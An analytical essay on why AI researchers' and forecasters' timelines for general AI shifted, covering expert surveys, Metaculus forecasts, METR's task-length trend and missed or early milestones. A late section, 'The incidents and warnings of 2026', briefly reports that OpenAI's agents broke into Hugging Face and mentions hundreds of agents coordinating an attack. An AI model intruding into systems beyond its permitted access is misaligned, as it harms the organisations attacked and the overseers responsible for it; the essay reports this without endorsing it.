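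Experience with AI also goes with higher expectations outside research, as *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found at Anthropic. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff but only 26% of US adults said it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. But the staff also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't show that using AI raised their expectations.

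ChatGPT could also have affected forecasts by attracting investment. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Researchers thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, but they considered all five inputs important, including funding. Someone who believed this and saw investors rush into AI after ChatGPT had reason to expect general AI sooner, even if the chatbot itself did not impress them.

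### Which forecasts moved?

Forecasts about language tasks moved more than forecasts about other tasks, as expected if language models changed researchers' minds, though the evidence is rough. Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers and reported how far the expected wait for AI to do each of 32 tasks fell between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who answered in years.

The expected wait fell by an average of 2.7 years for the 12 tasks that mainly involve language, speech or code, and by 1.0 year for the 10 that involve games or robots. About 1.2 years had passed between the surveys, so the expected dates for the language tasks moved about a year and a half earlier, while those for games and robots did not get any earlier. The wait for a program that could work out the physical laws of a virtual world grew by 3.5 years.

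These averages depend on how one sorts the tasks, and the figure for any single task is very uncertain. Bestselling fiction is the only task whose expected wait clearly fell by more than the passage of time would explain. That wait fell by 6.1 years (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7). For simple Python programs, the interval runs from a fall of 5.7 years to a slight rise.

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the date for the average task moved only one. Most tasks had little room to move, because researchers in 2023 expected 33 of the 39 on that year's list to be feasible within ten years. The job of AI researcher had more room, and its date moved about 25 years closer. If machines could do AI research that much sooner, everything still missing should arrive sooner too. Respondents may have reasoned this way, but AI Impacts did not ask them.

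### Were the milestones early?

Some forecasts were far off. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily check this, so judges usually wait until somebody has done the task. A forecast can therefore look too early when no laboratory was interested in the task.

| Task | Even chance forecast for | Who judged it, and how | Result |
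|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | Mid-2021 (2016 survey) | Zhang and colleagues: Pluribus beat top human players, July 2019 | Two years early |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Late 2033 (2016 survey) | Zhang and colleagues: Agent57 passed the human benchmark, March 2020 | More than 13 years early |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | Mid-2020 (2016 survey) | Zhang and colleagues: not achieved by January 2022 | Late |
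| Write simple Python code | About 2027 (2022 survey) | 80,000 Hours: met by 2024 at the latest | About three years early |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | OpenAI's claimed solution, 2026, if mathematicians confirm it | About 24 years early |

The last forecast, 27 years, comes from VentureBeat, which also gave a forecast of 22 years for proving publishable theorems. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could do either. The task also requires the system to solve the problem without further human input, so a confirmed proof alone would not show that AI had completed it.

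AlphaGo's victory does not count as success on the survey's Go task, which requires a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. The questionnaire gave estimates of 50,000 games played by Lee Sedol and 100 million by AlphaGo. Zhang and colleagues did not list the task among those achieved by January 2022.

Opinion about AI in mathematics contests had to change quickly. Grace and colleagues recall that in April 2024 Stanford's AI Index still described AI as behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The survey's Putnam task is different because it requires a program to match the best entrants. But a researcher who answered in December 2024 had seen a much stronger result than one who answered a year earlier.

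80,000 Hours concludes that researchers' forecasts have historically been too pessimistic. The Python task fits that conclusion, but the record up to 2022 was more mixed. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would complete about four tasks by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. AI completed the Atari task much earlier than forecast, but overall progress was, if anything, slightly behind schedule.

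Early milestones fit the timing of the surveys better than they first appear to. Up to 2022, milestones did not generally arrive earlier than forecast, and the HLMI date did not move. After that, AI began to manage language and coding tasks earlier than forecast, and the HLMI date moved. The main reason to doubt that milestones had a large independent effect is the lack of correlation in the 2019 data. They may mostly be another sign that AI has become more capable.

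### Colleagues, letters and the press

Researchers came to believe that general AI was nearer, but they do not seem to have simply absorbed the publicity about AI in spring 2023. Much of it concerned danger, yet their fears did not grow. The share giving at least a 10% chance that HLMI would be extremely bad for humanity, for example by causing extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The average probability fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. Most researchers also still thought that public concern about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research (59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023).

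The pattern was different in the next survey round. Portfolio reports that between 2023 and December 2024, the median answer to a direct question about the chance of extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only five years. AI Impacts put both results in the title of its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Belief that general AI is near and fear of it have not risen at the same pace, so the same wave of publicity probably did not drive both.

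Colleagues could still have influenced the dates researchers predicted. A researcher might ignore an open letter but notice that coworkers had started saying "ten years". In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 44% said "not much", so most did not think they were repeating the common view. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and researchers have misjudged opinion in their own field before.

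A better test would compare the spread of answers in the two years. If forecasters were imitating each other, their answers should have moved closer together, whereas a shared surprise could have shifted all the answers without narrowing the spread.

### Has "general AI" become easier?

AI Impacts defined HLMI the same way in 2023 as in 2016, so a changed idea of general AI can't by itself explain the jump in ESPAI. But many respondents may answer from a general impression and pay little attention to the wording. When asked about machines that can do everything, they might have pictured a humanlike robot before ChatGPT and a chatbot with a few more skills afterwards.

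If opinions moved merely because people had started to picture a chatbot, answers to vague questions should have changed more than answers to precise ones. But the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher, which is fairly definite, moved even further than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The date for full automation of labor also moved, by a similar proportion of the expected wait. A chatbot is no closer than most programs to doing the work of a surgeon or a plumber, so picturing one should not have led people to expect machines to be able to do every occupation sooner.

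Definitions matter more when comparing different polls. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said that AGI already existed, but the poll's definition was far easier to meet than ESPAI's, and some researchers in 2016 might have predicted such a system for the 2020s. The public's 2023 estimate that AGI was two years away probably also depended mostly on what people took the term to mean.

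### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Most forecasters who publish their dates for general AI moved them later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A change in definitions can't easily explain such a quick reversal, particularly on Metaculus, where the criteria stayed the same.

The median forecast on Metaculus's stricter question moved from July 2032 to June 2033 between readings in August and October 2025. Only two months had passed, too few to explain an 11-month shift, so forecasters had become more doubtful.

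OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many people found it disappointing. A new model can be better than the last one and still push dates later if forecasters had expected more, and expectations had risen as early dates spread after the first reasoning models. The invented researcher would lower her probability this time, because she had thought an impressive GPT-5 more likely if general AI was close. But GPT-5 can't have started the move to later dates, because Daniel Kokotajlo had already changed his from 2027 to 2028 in February, though the August reading may include some forecasts made after the launch.

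In 2026 the news was coding agents that could finish substantial projects, and people who wrote down their reasons repeatedly cited METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He argues that AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work and that its remaining faults are confusion, poor awareness of its situation, and difficulty acting on its own. He thinks METR's graph suggests that these faults are shrinking exponentially.

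Alexander also describes what could prove him wrong. Progress could outpace the trend if AI improves itself. It could also be slower than he expects if AI can't keep learning on the job, or if a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 slows it more than he anticipates. He allows for dates after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

An AI researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) planned around the same graph, assuming that the length of tasks AI completes with 50% success doubles every four months. The researcher said that if this is roughly true, "then you can put it on a calendar". The researcher's next landmark was a 40-hour task, equal to a working week. METR's stricter measure, which requires 80% success, was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it also doubled every four months, it would reach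 40 hours after 3.7 doublings, in about August 2027.

The AI Futures Project also reasons from a doubling time. Several forecasters can reach early dates separately and all be wrong for the same reason, if success on METR's software tasks turns out to be weak evidence of ability at other work. The influence of evidence is difficult to separate from the influence of colleagues here, because the chart that colleagues share is itself evidence.

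### Could an experiment settle it?

Surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT on opinions from the effect of the publicity about it, but an experiment could. For example, AI Impacts could show METR's graph to a random half of its respondents before asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Any difference between the halves beyond chance would come from the graph, and asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

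An experiment on a related subject is a reason for caution about the first answer. Grace and colleagues describe a test in which college graduates estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events unrelated to AI gave far lower figures, and estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. An experimenter who found that a graph changed people's forecast dates would have to check that it had changed their beliefs about AI rather than just suggested a number.

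In spring 2026, METR published its 3.1-hour result three days before the LEAP panel's survey closed, so some panelists may have answered before the news and some after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only one median for the whole period. Comparing the early and late answers would be close to a natural experiment and could show how much a single result matters to forecasters, though people who answer in the last three days of a survey may differ from those who answer at once.

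Since mid-2025, the panel has come to expect AI to have a greater effect on society, and this change is easier to date. The panelists finished answering two months before the first of that summer's agent incidents became public, so those incidents did not contribute to the change.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

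Americans were worried about AI long before the incidents. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for people to control. In the December 2024 ESPAI, 51% of the researchers surveyed already gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable disaster. A high level of fear in autumn 2026 therefore doesn't show that the incidents caused it.

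Researchers may have become more in favor of slowing AI down. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced work. This is probably the Cybernews poll, in which, according to Playtech, almost 40% wanted to slow it. The two surveys asked different questions, and the newer one had 103 volunteers while the ESPAI had thousands of respondents, so together they are weak evidence for what looks like a large change.

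Beliefs about how soon general AI would arrive did shift during those months. More Americans in September than in August expected a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030, and Metaculus's forecast date for general AI, under its stricter definition, moved almost two years earlier between July and late October. The effect of the incidents is hard to isolate because GPT-6 Astra also appeared in September and more than doubled the best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's mathematical results followed. These advances were good reason for a forecaster to choose an earlier date, even without having heard of the break-in.

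The incidents were also evidence of AI's capability. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack are more alarming than a chatbot that gives bad advice, and they are also better at long, complicated work. Concern about AI can also include a belief about timing. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major threat to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Anyone who holds that view must think such a system could exist by 2031.

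Believing that general AI is near may make people more concerned about it, more than concern makes them believe it is near. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This connection was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and other US workers, even though the staff expected much more from AI by 2030.
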